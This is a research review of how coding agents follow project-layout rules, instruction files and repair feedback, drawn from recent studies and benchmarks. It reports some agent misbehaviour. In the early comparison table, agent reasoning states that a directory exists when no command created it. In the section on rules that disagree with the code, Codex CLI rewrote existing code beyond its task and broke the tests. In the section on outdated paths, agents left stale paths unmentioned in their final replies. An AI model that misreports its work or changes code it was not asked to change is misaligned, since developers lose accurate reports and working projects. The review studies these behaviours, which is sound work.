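| Habit | Run the task with no requested layout | The agent again omits `migrations` and creates the tables in code elsewhere, such as `src/models` |
| Training rewards | Compare copies of a model trained with and without a reward for layout | Only the copy trained with the reward reliably creates the directory |
| Number of instructions | Request only `migrations` and remove the other structural requirements | The directory appears |
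| Position | Move `migrations` to the top of the list | The directory appears, and the path now at the bottom is sometimes missing |
| Early stopping | Read the end of the session log, then tell the agent to continue | The directory was still on the agent's to-do list, and the agent now creates it |
| Reasoning | Run the task with reasoning on and off | The omission rate changes, or the reasoning states that the directory exists when no command created it |
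| Ambiguity | State that every path must exist | The directory appears without any other change |

A developer can make most of these comparisons by editing the prompt, but only someone who can train the model can test the explanation based on rewards. That explanation also overlaps with the one based on habit, because training produces the habits. Prompting the model without requesting a layout can reveal its default, but not which stage of training created it.

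One run of each version would prove little, because the same prompt can produce different projects. Suppose `migrations` is missing from 30% of runs with the original prompt and from 10% with the changed one. The developer would need about 60 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It makes sense to check the session log first, because that requires no extra runs. There the developer can see whether the agent created the directory and later deleted it, wrote it outside the workspace, or stopped before reaching it. If `migrations` never appears in the log after the prompt, early stopping, forgetting and ambiguity all remain possible, and the developer has to vary the prompt to tell them apart.

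## Do agents follow layout rules kept in an instruction file?

A developer can put the ten paths and the dependency rule in AGENTS.md instead of repeating them in every prompt. It is hard to tell whether the agent follows them there, because studies of instruction files mostly test other kinds of rules, such as coding conventions, test commands and comments.

### How the file reaches the model

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two agents deliver the file. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt, with an introduction telling the model to follow the instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message, inside an INSTRUCTIONS tag but without that introduction. Both agents place the user's personal instruction file,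 which covers all their projects, before the project's own file.

Unlike the instruction file, the project's code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to prioritize system and user messages over tool output, to stop text hidden in a web page from redirecting an agent. If AGENTS.md requires `src/repositories` but the existing code uses `src/data`, the model therefore receives the required path as an instruction and the actual path as information.

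Claude Code also reads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory when it works on files there, so a developer could keep the rules for `src/repositories` in that directory. Since 18 September 2026, it has read AGENTS.md without needing a special import line.

### What projects put in the files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports an October 2026 census of 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their root directory, compared with 59.6% of the 89 most popular repositories.

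Zarzycki treated each repository's two files as one instruction set and used language models to split the sets into 341,852 statements and label each statement. The median set had 818 words, and 98.2% of sets contained at least one rule. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents.

The rules most often concerned code conventions (in 74.4% of repositories), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). Statements about the project itself appeared in 86.2% of sets, but only 54.3% had a rule on that subject. These topic figures are rough. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements without seeing the models' labels, he and the models agreed on the subject area only 43% to 50% of the time, and on whether a statement was a description or a rule 82%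 to 83% of the time.

"Database code is in `src/repositories`" describes the project, while "Put all database code in `src/repositories`" is a rule about new code. A developer may write the first and mean the second, so the agent has to guess which is intended. A stated reason could help, but 74.0% of directives come without one.

### Compliance in real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files with the work agents did under them. They linked 621 distinct versions of these files to 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files, but the researchers could evaluate only 2,053 of them.

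| Requirement for staying in the study | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| The model extracted it from a file | 14,902 |
| The file states it explicitly | 10,324 |
| It prescribes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Files or commit details can show whether the agent complied | 6,552 |
| The researchers obtained an acceptable checking script | 4,123 |
| At least one relevant commit exists | 2,053 |

"Run the linter", for example, is explicit and concrete but leaves no trace in the files, so it dropped out at the fourth step.

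For each remaining instruction, another language model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results matched another script's on enough of the pairs. They then ran each accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, such as `.py`, which produced 18,594 verdicts.

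On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some.

This split is partly due to small samples. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 540 had exactly one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% of them either always or never, compared with 91.7% in the full set.

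The table shows the results for the seven categories with at least 40 instructions and a bearing on how code is written or organised.

| Category | Instructions evaluated | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
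| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Architecture is the category closest to the rules in this reference, and its median of zero means that agents never followed at least half of the architecture instructions. But there were only 40 such instructions, and the difference from other categories was not statistically significant after Voria and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Some layout rules may also be in other categories, since a rule about where to put tests could easily count as a testing instruction.

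Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than those of Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). The comparison doesn't adjust for what each agent's files required, so Copilot may have had easier rules.

### Errors in both directions

Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance when a commit touches nothing relevant to the rule. The filter by file type is meant to exclude such commits, but it can let some through. Under a rule about database code in `src/repositories`, a commit that corrects a spelling mistake in another Python file would pass the filter, and one of these scripts would record it as compliant. This error overstates how often agents follow the rules.

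Other errors make agents look less compliant than they are. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If the lending service's rule were "put data access in `src/repositories`, for example in `loans.py`", such a script might fail every commit that lacked a file called `loans.py`. The scripts also check whole files, not just the changed lines, so they can count a violation against an agent that was there before its change.

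Nearly three in ten of the inspected scripts were wrong. Scripts that are too permissive understate non-compliance, but a script that is far too strict will tend to fail every commit. Some of the 37.3% of instructions that agents "never" followed may therefore be ones whose scripts almost no commit could pass. Voria and colleagues call the measured non-compliance a lower bound, but that holds only for the errors from permissive scripts, and they say they can't quantify the net effect.

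They also had no comparison commits made without the instructions, so an agent that always followed a naming rule might have used those names without being told to.

### One rule in 1,650 sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* avoids both problems by testing a single rule that no agent would follow by accident. Every new or modified function had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. A parser could check this exactly. When agents weren't given the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

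The study covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions in two TypeScript projects. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment varied four features of the instruction files, usually one at a time, with 50 sessions for each version. The table shows the share of functions that had the comment.

| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
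| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md added, with two subdirectory files added as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A separate Bayesian analysis favoured no effect for length and contradiction, by factors of about 10 and 19 respectively. Effects of up to about six percentage points remain possible for position and number of files.

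The task made a much larger difference. Compliance was 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar and 71.3% when it built a new analytics page, although both tasks involved 15 to 18 functions. Compliance was 82.6% and 84.4% in two tasks that needed about one function each.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% would be at about 69% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven. In the analytics task's component files (reusable parts of a page), the comment appeared in 98% of functions 1 to 3 of the session, 66% of functions 4 to 15 and 14% of functions 16 to 23. Compliance stayed high throughout in files that defined whole pages. A task that added a login system showed no overall decline.

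In sessions with at least one omission, the agents typically first left out the comment at the fourth function but still added it to 55.0% of the functions after that, so they had not simply lost the rule. The decline also appeared in the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the decline emerged only during the analysis and was not among the study's original questions, it needs a replication designed to test it.

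A decline like this would probably matter more for layout rules that apply to every new query than for one-off requirements such as creating `migrations`.

### Whether the form of the rules matters

Canedo's comparison of five design formats is relevant to how to word an instruction file, although the agents received the design in the conversation rather than in a file.

A model judge rated each program from 1 to 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average rating differed by only 0.17 points between the best and worst formats. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the average ranged from 5.58 with prose to 7.25 with OpenAPI, a standard notation for web interfaces.

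Automated checks found ten rule violations in the three programs Haiku wrote from prose instructions and none in the three it wrote from the TypeScript format, in which the dependency rule was also written as a file pattern. The TypeScript format was the only one in which all six models scored 100% on automated compliance.

But the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs in that format an average of 4.50, the lowest rating of any model and format. In 11 of the 90 trials, the automated check found no violations but the judge gave 5 or less for keeping to the constraints, for example because one service reached another through the router. The ratings are also noisy, since each combination had only three trials.

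Precise notation therefore seems worth using mainly for weaker models. With Sonnet 4.6, a format that combined diagrams with numbered constraints used about 1,060,000 tokens per program, compared with 433,000 for prose, and the ratings were almost the same.

### Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

An agent can follow an instruction file's rules without doing the task better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich measured how instruction files affect task success. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. They tested Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

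Instruction files that the agents generated themselves lowered average success by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these effects was distinguishable from chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

Generated files increased the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, Sonnet 4.5's cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30, and GPT-5.2's rose from $0.38 to $0.54. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions well, so they explored and tested more. Repository overviews, a common part of such files, did not help.

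The evidence is mixed on how instruction files affect running time and token use. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that the README doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions. By that standard, the rule that only repositories may query the database is worth including, but an overview of the lending service's directories probably isn't. Their benchmark could not measure the value of such a rule because it scores only whether tests pass.

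### Rules that disagree with the code

Instruction files can fall behind the project. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file required `print` for status messages but the code used logging. The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. For each kind of choice, some projects swapped the file's convention and the code's convention, so a model's own preferences could not explain the result.

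Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI reported it in two runs, and in 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its reply. With this addition, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%. They stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

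Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to models prioritising instructions over tool output. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a sentence telling agents how to resolve the conflict might work whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to deliver the same outdated rule as tool output and see whether agents still preferred it to the code.

The sentence could also lead agents to break layout rules. If a team is moving its queries from `src/routes` to `src/repositories`, the instruction file may describe the new layout before the code follows it. An agent that gives the code precedence would then keep putting queries in `src/routes`. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the instruction file was out of date.

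### Outdated paths

A wrong path differs from a wrong convention because the agent can discover that the path doesn't exist. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from open-source projects. One gave a test command for a directory that had moved, another gave the old location of a file, and the third explained how to add a component in a directory that no longer existed.

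Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs in these projects. Each bug came with three versions of the instruction file, in which the line was outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

| Outdated line | Left in the file | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
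| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The rows differ largely because of what the tasks needed. Every fix ended with a test run, so the test command was always relevant. No task needed the file whose location was wrong. The procedure mattered most when the bug report was vague. With vague reports, agents looked in the old directory in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function.

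The procedure is the closest of the three to a layout rule because it specifies where a certain kind of code belongs. Removing it did not fully solve the problem, because in 20 runs agents guessed the old directory from the structure of the rest of the code.

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a success rate would not have revealed the wrong paths. Sonnet 5.5 needed more tool calls with the outdated test command (7.8) than with the corrected one (5.8), although this result was exploratory. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The way it shortened the command's output also hid the error status. After using an old path, agents found the right one in 130 of 133 runs, but none corrected the instruction file, and only 21 mentioned the problem in their final reply.

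### Why the rates differ so much

A rate of 90.1% and an average of 59.8% look contradictory, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Rule | When it applied | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | Coding conventions | Four or five choices in every task | 90.1% of choices |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Test command | Every task | 98% of runs |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Procedure | Some tasks | 69% of runs |
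| Mehtiyev and colleagues | File location | No task | 0% of runs |
| *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* | A comment | Every function | 60% to 68% of functions |
| Voria and colleagues | 2,053 real instructions | Any commit with a relevant file type | 59.8% on average |

Whether a rule was relevant to the task probably explains much of the gap. Xu and Wu designed each task so that the agent could not avoid the choice. Voria and colleagues had to infer relevance from file types, so their scripts could fail a commit even when the agent had no reason to apply the rule. An average can be misleading when relevance varies. For the three outdated lines, agents used the old paths in 133 of 244 runs (55%), but they used one line almost always and another never, depending on the task.

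Faulty scripts may explain more of it, but not all. The comment study had an exact check and a rule that applied to every function, yet compliance was only about two thirds. Having to apply the rule repeatedly is the more likely reason there, since compliance was above 80% in the tasks with about one function.

The studies also used different models. Xu and Wu used models from the second half of 2026, as did Mehtiyev and colleagues, while the comment study mostly used Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may follow such rules more reliably, but no study has tested the same rules on both generations.

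Mehtiyev and colleagues summarise an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues that distinguishes whether agents obey a written rule from whether they need one. Agents chose the preferred implementation in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in 0% when the standard prescribed a worse option. In that setting, the written rule almost entirely determined which implementation agents chose.

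For the lending service, these results suggest that an agent will usually follow a rule such as "put new database queries in `src/repositories`" when the task plainly calls for a new query. The agent is more likely to break the rule in a long session with dozens of queries, or when it is changing a route and doesn't recognise that it is adding data access. The developer can measure the rule's effect by running the same task with and without it and counting the queries placed outside `src/repositories`.

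## Does telling a model what it missed repair the omission?

If the lending service is missing `migrations` and `tests/integration`, the developer can name the two paths and ask for them. In experiments on short programs, such feedback usually raises compliance. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the feedback itself, because any second attempt gives the model another chance to succeed.

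### The loop and three grades of feedback

A feedback loop has five steps:

1. The model generates a program.
2. A checker compares the program with the requirements.
3. The software around the model reports the result.
4. The model generates a new version.
5. The loop stops when a version passes or when it reaches a limit on rounds.

Developers limit the number of repair rounds because one repair can introduce a new fault, and the loop might otherwise never end. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Three the Magic Number?* that developers often set the limit at three or five rounds without testing whether that is enough.

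The report in step 3 can contain more or less information.

| Grade of feedback | Message for the lending service | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reminder | "Make sure the project has the requested structure" | Nothing new |
| Pass or fail | "The project does not have the requested structure" | Something is wrong |
| List of violations | "Missing: `migrations`, `tests/integration`" | Which paths to create |

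A script that checks a directory layout has to find the missing paths to report pass or fail, so listing them takes no more work.

The value of feedback also depends on what the first prompt left out. Kiecker and colleagues ran two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes and repairs code. When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 4.6%. When the tests appeared only in the feedback, the first repair raised the share almost tenfold. The lending prompt already lists all ten paths, so a report of missing paths gives the model no new requirement. Large gains from test feedback may therefore not carry over to layout.

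### Four rounds of feedback in MultiCodeIF

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* introduced MultiCodeIF in July 2025, a benchmark that tests this kind of feedback loop on coding constraints. It has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. 1,526 tasks have one constraint, and 495 have more than one. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the tasks from samples of real code, and people reviewed them.

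The constraints fall into 27 types, such as using the pandas library, naming variables in a certain style or returning a list. Programs check 16 types, and GPT-4-Turbo judges the other 11. None concerns which files exist or where they go.

When a program fails, the repair prompt tells the model that its code "did not meet the constraints" and names them. It also includes the previous code, repeats the original task and asks for new code with no explanation. The score after *k* rounds of repair is called IFRepair@*k*:

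```
IFRepair@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ Π_c sat(c, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)
```

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *y*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the program for task *i* after *k* rounds. The term sat is 1 if that program meets constraint *c* and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the hard satisfaction rate after *k* rounds.

Two models went through the loop. In the table, "failures repaired" is each round's gain divided by the failures that remained before that round. For example, Claude gained 8.2 points out of a possible 37.0 in its first round.

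| Round | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failures repaired | GPT-4o | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | | 62.1% | |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22% | 70.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 18% | 74.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 25% | 77.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 6% | 78.6% | 4% |

Claude repaired as large a share of its remaining failures in the third round as in the first, and then almost stopped improving. After four rounds, about 45% of Claude's original failures and 56% of GPT-4o's remained unrepaired.

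The score can hardly fall in a loop like this, because the loop sends back only the programs that failed and leaves the others unchanged. The score would rise even if the feedback were useless, as long as the model sometimes succeeded by chance. If every retry had a 22% chance of success regardless of the message, Claude's score would reach 86% after four rounds, slightly higher than its actual score. The experiment never had the models retry without feedback, so it doesn't show that the feedback is why the loop works.

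Checker errors also raise the score. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of faulty programs, and its errors are independent. A program that stays faulty through four retries would have a 19% chance of being accepted on one of them, which would end the loop. This matters for the 11 types that a model judges, but wouldn't affect a plain comparison of paths.

The starting scores equal the two models' averages on the single-constraint tasks, so the loop apparently ran only on those tasks. With one constraint, a model that is told what it violated learns little more than that it failed. A list of ten paths is more like the multi-constraint tasks, where models did much worse even before feedback. As the number of data-structure constraints rises from one to four, the average across the five models tested in that category falls from 49.3% to 15.7%. The fall from 54.5% to 18.8% given in the paper's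 abstract is GPT-4o's result in the same category.

### Thirteen models and one design pattern

Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026), in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, compared all three grades of feedback directly. They asked 13 models to solve 164 small Java tasks and to write the main class of each solution as a Singleton. A Singleton is a class that can have only one instance, which the rest of the program reaches through a shared access point. Programmers use it for a database connection, for example. The pattern is a requirement about how code is organised, but only within one class.

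A program searched the code for three features of a Singleton: a private constructor with no public one, a private static field for the instance, and a public static method that gives access to it. The score is the average share of these features that were present. The formula printed in the paper counts missing features instead, but the reported scores are clearly based on features present, because programs written without any request for a Singleton scored 0 and models that always produced one scored 100.

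Each model had up to ten attempts under each of four strategies:

- **Reminder:** the researchers asked for a Singleton and repeated the request after each attempt, along with the latest code.
- **Pass or fail:** they told the model that its code did not contain a correct Singleton.
- **List:** they also named the checks that had failed.
- **List with examples:** they added two correct Singleton classes.

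Kjellberg and colleagues call the first strategy "guiding with instructions". Because it also allowed ten attempts, it partly controls for the benefit of trying again. The table shows scores for seven of the models.

| Model | Reminder | Pass or fail | List | List with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
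| Gemma 3 4B | 87.2 | 78.1 | 82.9 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 16B | 34.1 | 54.5 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 32.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 85.4 |
| Code Llama 70B | 14.2 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Eight of the 13 models scored between 98.6 and 100 with reminders alone, so feedback could barely improve their scores. It helped some of the others a lot. DeepSeek Coder v2 rose from 34.1 to 54.5 when it was told that it had failed, and to 80.1 when it was told which checks it had failed. This is good evidence that specific feedback can help more than another attempt.

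It didn't help every model. Code Llama reached only 36.4 with the list. In the reminder condition, 76% of its compiler errors came from replies that contained text and no code, and a list of missing class features doesn't address that. Gemma 3 4B did worse with every kind of feedback than with reminders, and adding examples halved its score.

The pattern also affected whether the programs worked. This table gives the share of tasks whose tests passed when nobody asked for a Singleton, and the change in percentage points under each strategy.

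| Model | No Singleton requested | Reminder | Pass or fail | List | List with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | +55.5 | +61.0 | +64.0 | +22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.9% | +34.1 | +28.7 | +31.7 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.5% | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 16B | 61.0% | −26.2 | −9.8 | −11.0 | −17.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | −21.3 | −21.3 | −22.0 | −32.3 |

The largest gains probably have little to do with Singletons. In *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini solved 71.7% of the same benchmark's Java tasks without any feedback. A starting point of 4.3% suggests that something in the first prompt led to replies the tests could not use, and that the later prompts happened to fix it.

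The losses are easier to believe. Kjellberg and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek Coder v2 stopped following the original task and implemented the Singleton pattern correctly in code that did the wrong thing. Their feedback messages contain the code and the complaint but not the task, while the repair prompt in MultiCodeIF repeats the task. Including the full task in every round is an easy precaution.

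### Feedback on whole projects

ProjectGen, a framework by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is closer to the lending service because its feedback covers files and directories. It builds a Python project in three stages, and a judge checks each stage before the next begins.

| Stage | What the model writes | What the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A tree of files, classes and functions | Departures from the requested paths and names, circular dependencies |
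| Skeleton | Source files whose functions contain only `pass` | Compiler errors, missing or extra files and directories, mismatched functions |
| Code | The function bodies | Failed tests, their likely causes and the files to change |

The first two judges therefore give feedback about structure, and the third about behaviour. Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' effect by removing all three at once and counting the tests the finished projects passed.

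| Projects | Model | Without judges | With judges | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 small | DeepSeek-V3 | 34 | 52 | 124 |
| 10 small | GPT-4o | 32 | 47 | 124 |
| 18 larger | DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 160 | 3,348 |
| 18 larger | GPT-4o | 25 | 310 | 3,348 |

The most striking jump, GPT-4o's rise from 25 passed tests to 310, comes from a single project. It passed none of the tests for PyJWT, a library for login tokens, without the judges and 285 with them. On the other 17 projects, it passed 25 tests in total either way. A project that can't be imported fails all its tests, so repairing one import can turn hundreds of failures into passes. The gains on the small projects are spread more widely, so they are better evidence that the loop helps.

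Neither set of results isolates feedback about structure, because the judges that check paths were removed together with the one that runs the tests. The outcome measure doesn't capture layout either. The clearest evidence about layout is a comparison of file counts for DeepSeek-V3. For projects with more than 15 files, ProjectGen struggled to produce a similar number, even though its input included the full directory tree and a judge checked for missing paths.

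The loop's design may explain this. The skeleton judge is a language model that gives an overall score out of ten, and a score of 8 is enough to continue. After three rounds, the project moves to the next stage whatever its score. A skeleton could therefore move on without a requested file.

Test feedback also reveals missing parts slowly. Most errors in the larger projects were failed imports, and each round typically reported only the first error. If the lending service had four missing modules, a loop driven by tests might need four rounds to find them, while a comparison with the manifest would list all four at once. But tests can reveal missing parts that no manifest lists. In one small project, the third judge reported that a function called `valid_year` was missing, although the requirements had never mentioned it. After the model added the function, three more tests passed.

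LLMLOOP runs Java code through five feedback loops, none of which covers requested structure. They deal with compiler errors, failures in supplied tests, warnings from a code-quality tool, failures in generated tests, and weaknesses in those generated tests. Ravi and colleagues tried LLMLOOP on 164 small tasks with GPT-4o mini. The share solved rose from 71.7% to 76.4% after the compiler loop and to 79.5% after the supplied tests. The other three loops together raised it to 80.9%.

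A structural rule fits naturally in the code-quality loop because the loop's tool, PMD, accepts custom rules. A developer could add a rule that forbids services from importing routes, and the loop would report violations like any other warning. Ravi and colleagues used the loop for general flaws such as unused variables, and it barely changed the share of tasks solved.

None of these results shows how often an agent restores missing directories after receiving a report. To measure this, a researcher could collect incomplete versions of the lending service and test each one under four conditions. In three of them, an agent would receive the incomplete project with either a reminder, a pass or fail result, or a list of missing paths. In the fourth, it would start the project again from scratch. Comparing the paths and running the tests afterwards would show whether the directories came back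 and whether anything else broke. The researcher should also check that the restored directories aren't empty.

### Starting again instead of repairing

A repair is worthwhile only if it does better than a fresh attempt at the same cost. Olausson and colleagues made this point in 2023. According to *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), they found that GPT-4 benefited from repairing its own code, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. Repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples.

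*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the objection with a placebo. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries for each failure. In one condition, the model received only the original prompt again. In another, it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, with no details. The other two added the test output, either alone or with an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

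| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output raised the smallest model's score 12 points above its first attempt but left it six points below the score from fresh attempts. The test output was never measurably better than the empty notice.

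Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the earlier program. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The loss also appeared in another family of models and shrank as first attempts improved. At seven billion parameters, results under the different conditions did not differ significantly.

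Arimbur's comparison on 164 short Python tasks is more favorable to repair. With up to five attempts, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the tasks by repair and 90.9% with fresh samples, and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% both ways. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh samples, solving 79.9% compared with 76.8% by repair. The two methods used different amounts of randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

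Arimbur also found that repair used fewer tokens, about half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped at the first success, while the fresh condition drew all five samples for every task. When Verma let every condition stop at the first success, fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size. *Dr. Boot* (2025) likewise reports that on a set of short Python tasks, repair rarely beat drawing twice as many samples.

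The results of Ravi and colleagues appear to favour feedback. One pass through LLMLOOP's feedback loops solved 80.9% of tasks on average, while only 76.2% were solved by at least one of ten baseline runs. But LLMLOOP's default setting removes randomness from the model's choices. If the baseline used that setting, its ten runs were mostly copies of one another and a poor test of fresh sampling.

All of these experiments used short functions, which are quick to regenerate and whose faults are usually in the logic. When a project is missing a directory, a repair only has to add it, while rebuilding the whole lending service takes a full session and may leave out a different path. Anchoring also becomes useful, because a developer who has eight correct paths wants them to stay as they are.

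The type of error matters too. In Arimbur's tests, models repaired about 77% of errors where the message named an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% of errors where the program gave a wrong answer. A report that `migrations` is missing is more like the first kind, so when one or two paths are absent, feedback is probably better than starting again, even for models that gain nothing from it on logic errors. If the agent wrote the whole service in a single `main.py`, a fresh attempt may be better, since a model that starts from that file is likely to keep its design.

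### Correction without a checker

A developer could skip the checker and ask the model to review its own work. In Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a model criticises and revises its own output in turns. They reported gains on many kinds of task. Later that year, Huang and colleagues cautioned that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

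In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly told two small models to find and fix bugs in submitted programs, 40 for each of 20 programming problems. The models never received test results or earlier versions of the programs. The researchers counted how often a round of fixing repaired a faulty program and how often it broke a correct one.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and rewrote the whole file each round, it broke 16.5% of correct versions and repaired 4.0% of faulty ones. When it started from faulty programs, it broke 7.3% of correct versions and repaired 10.1% of faulty ones. Results were worse when the model could change only one passage per round. Starting from faulty programs, it then broke 26.1% of correct versions and repaired 2.3% of faulty ones. Some runs ended with the model repeatedly making and undoing the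 same change.

A checker prevents most of this damage by taking a program out of the loop once it passes. Without a checker, the model keeps editing code that was already correct. In the lending service, an agent told to "fix the structure" of a complete project might move files that were in the right place.

Stronger models are better at finding faults on their own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions and asked two models to improve the answers. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits which database records a command deletes. The table shows the share of errors the models fixed, averaged over the four kinds of error.

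| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Feedback helped the smaller model more, but even for Gemini 3 Flash it removed about two thirds of the remaining errors. These averages don't show how well the models restored deleted details in particular.

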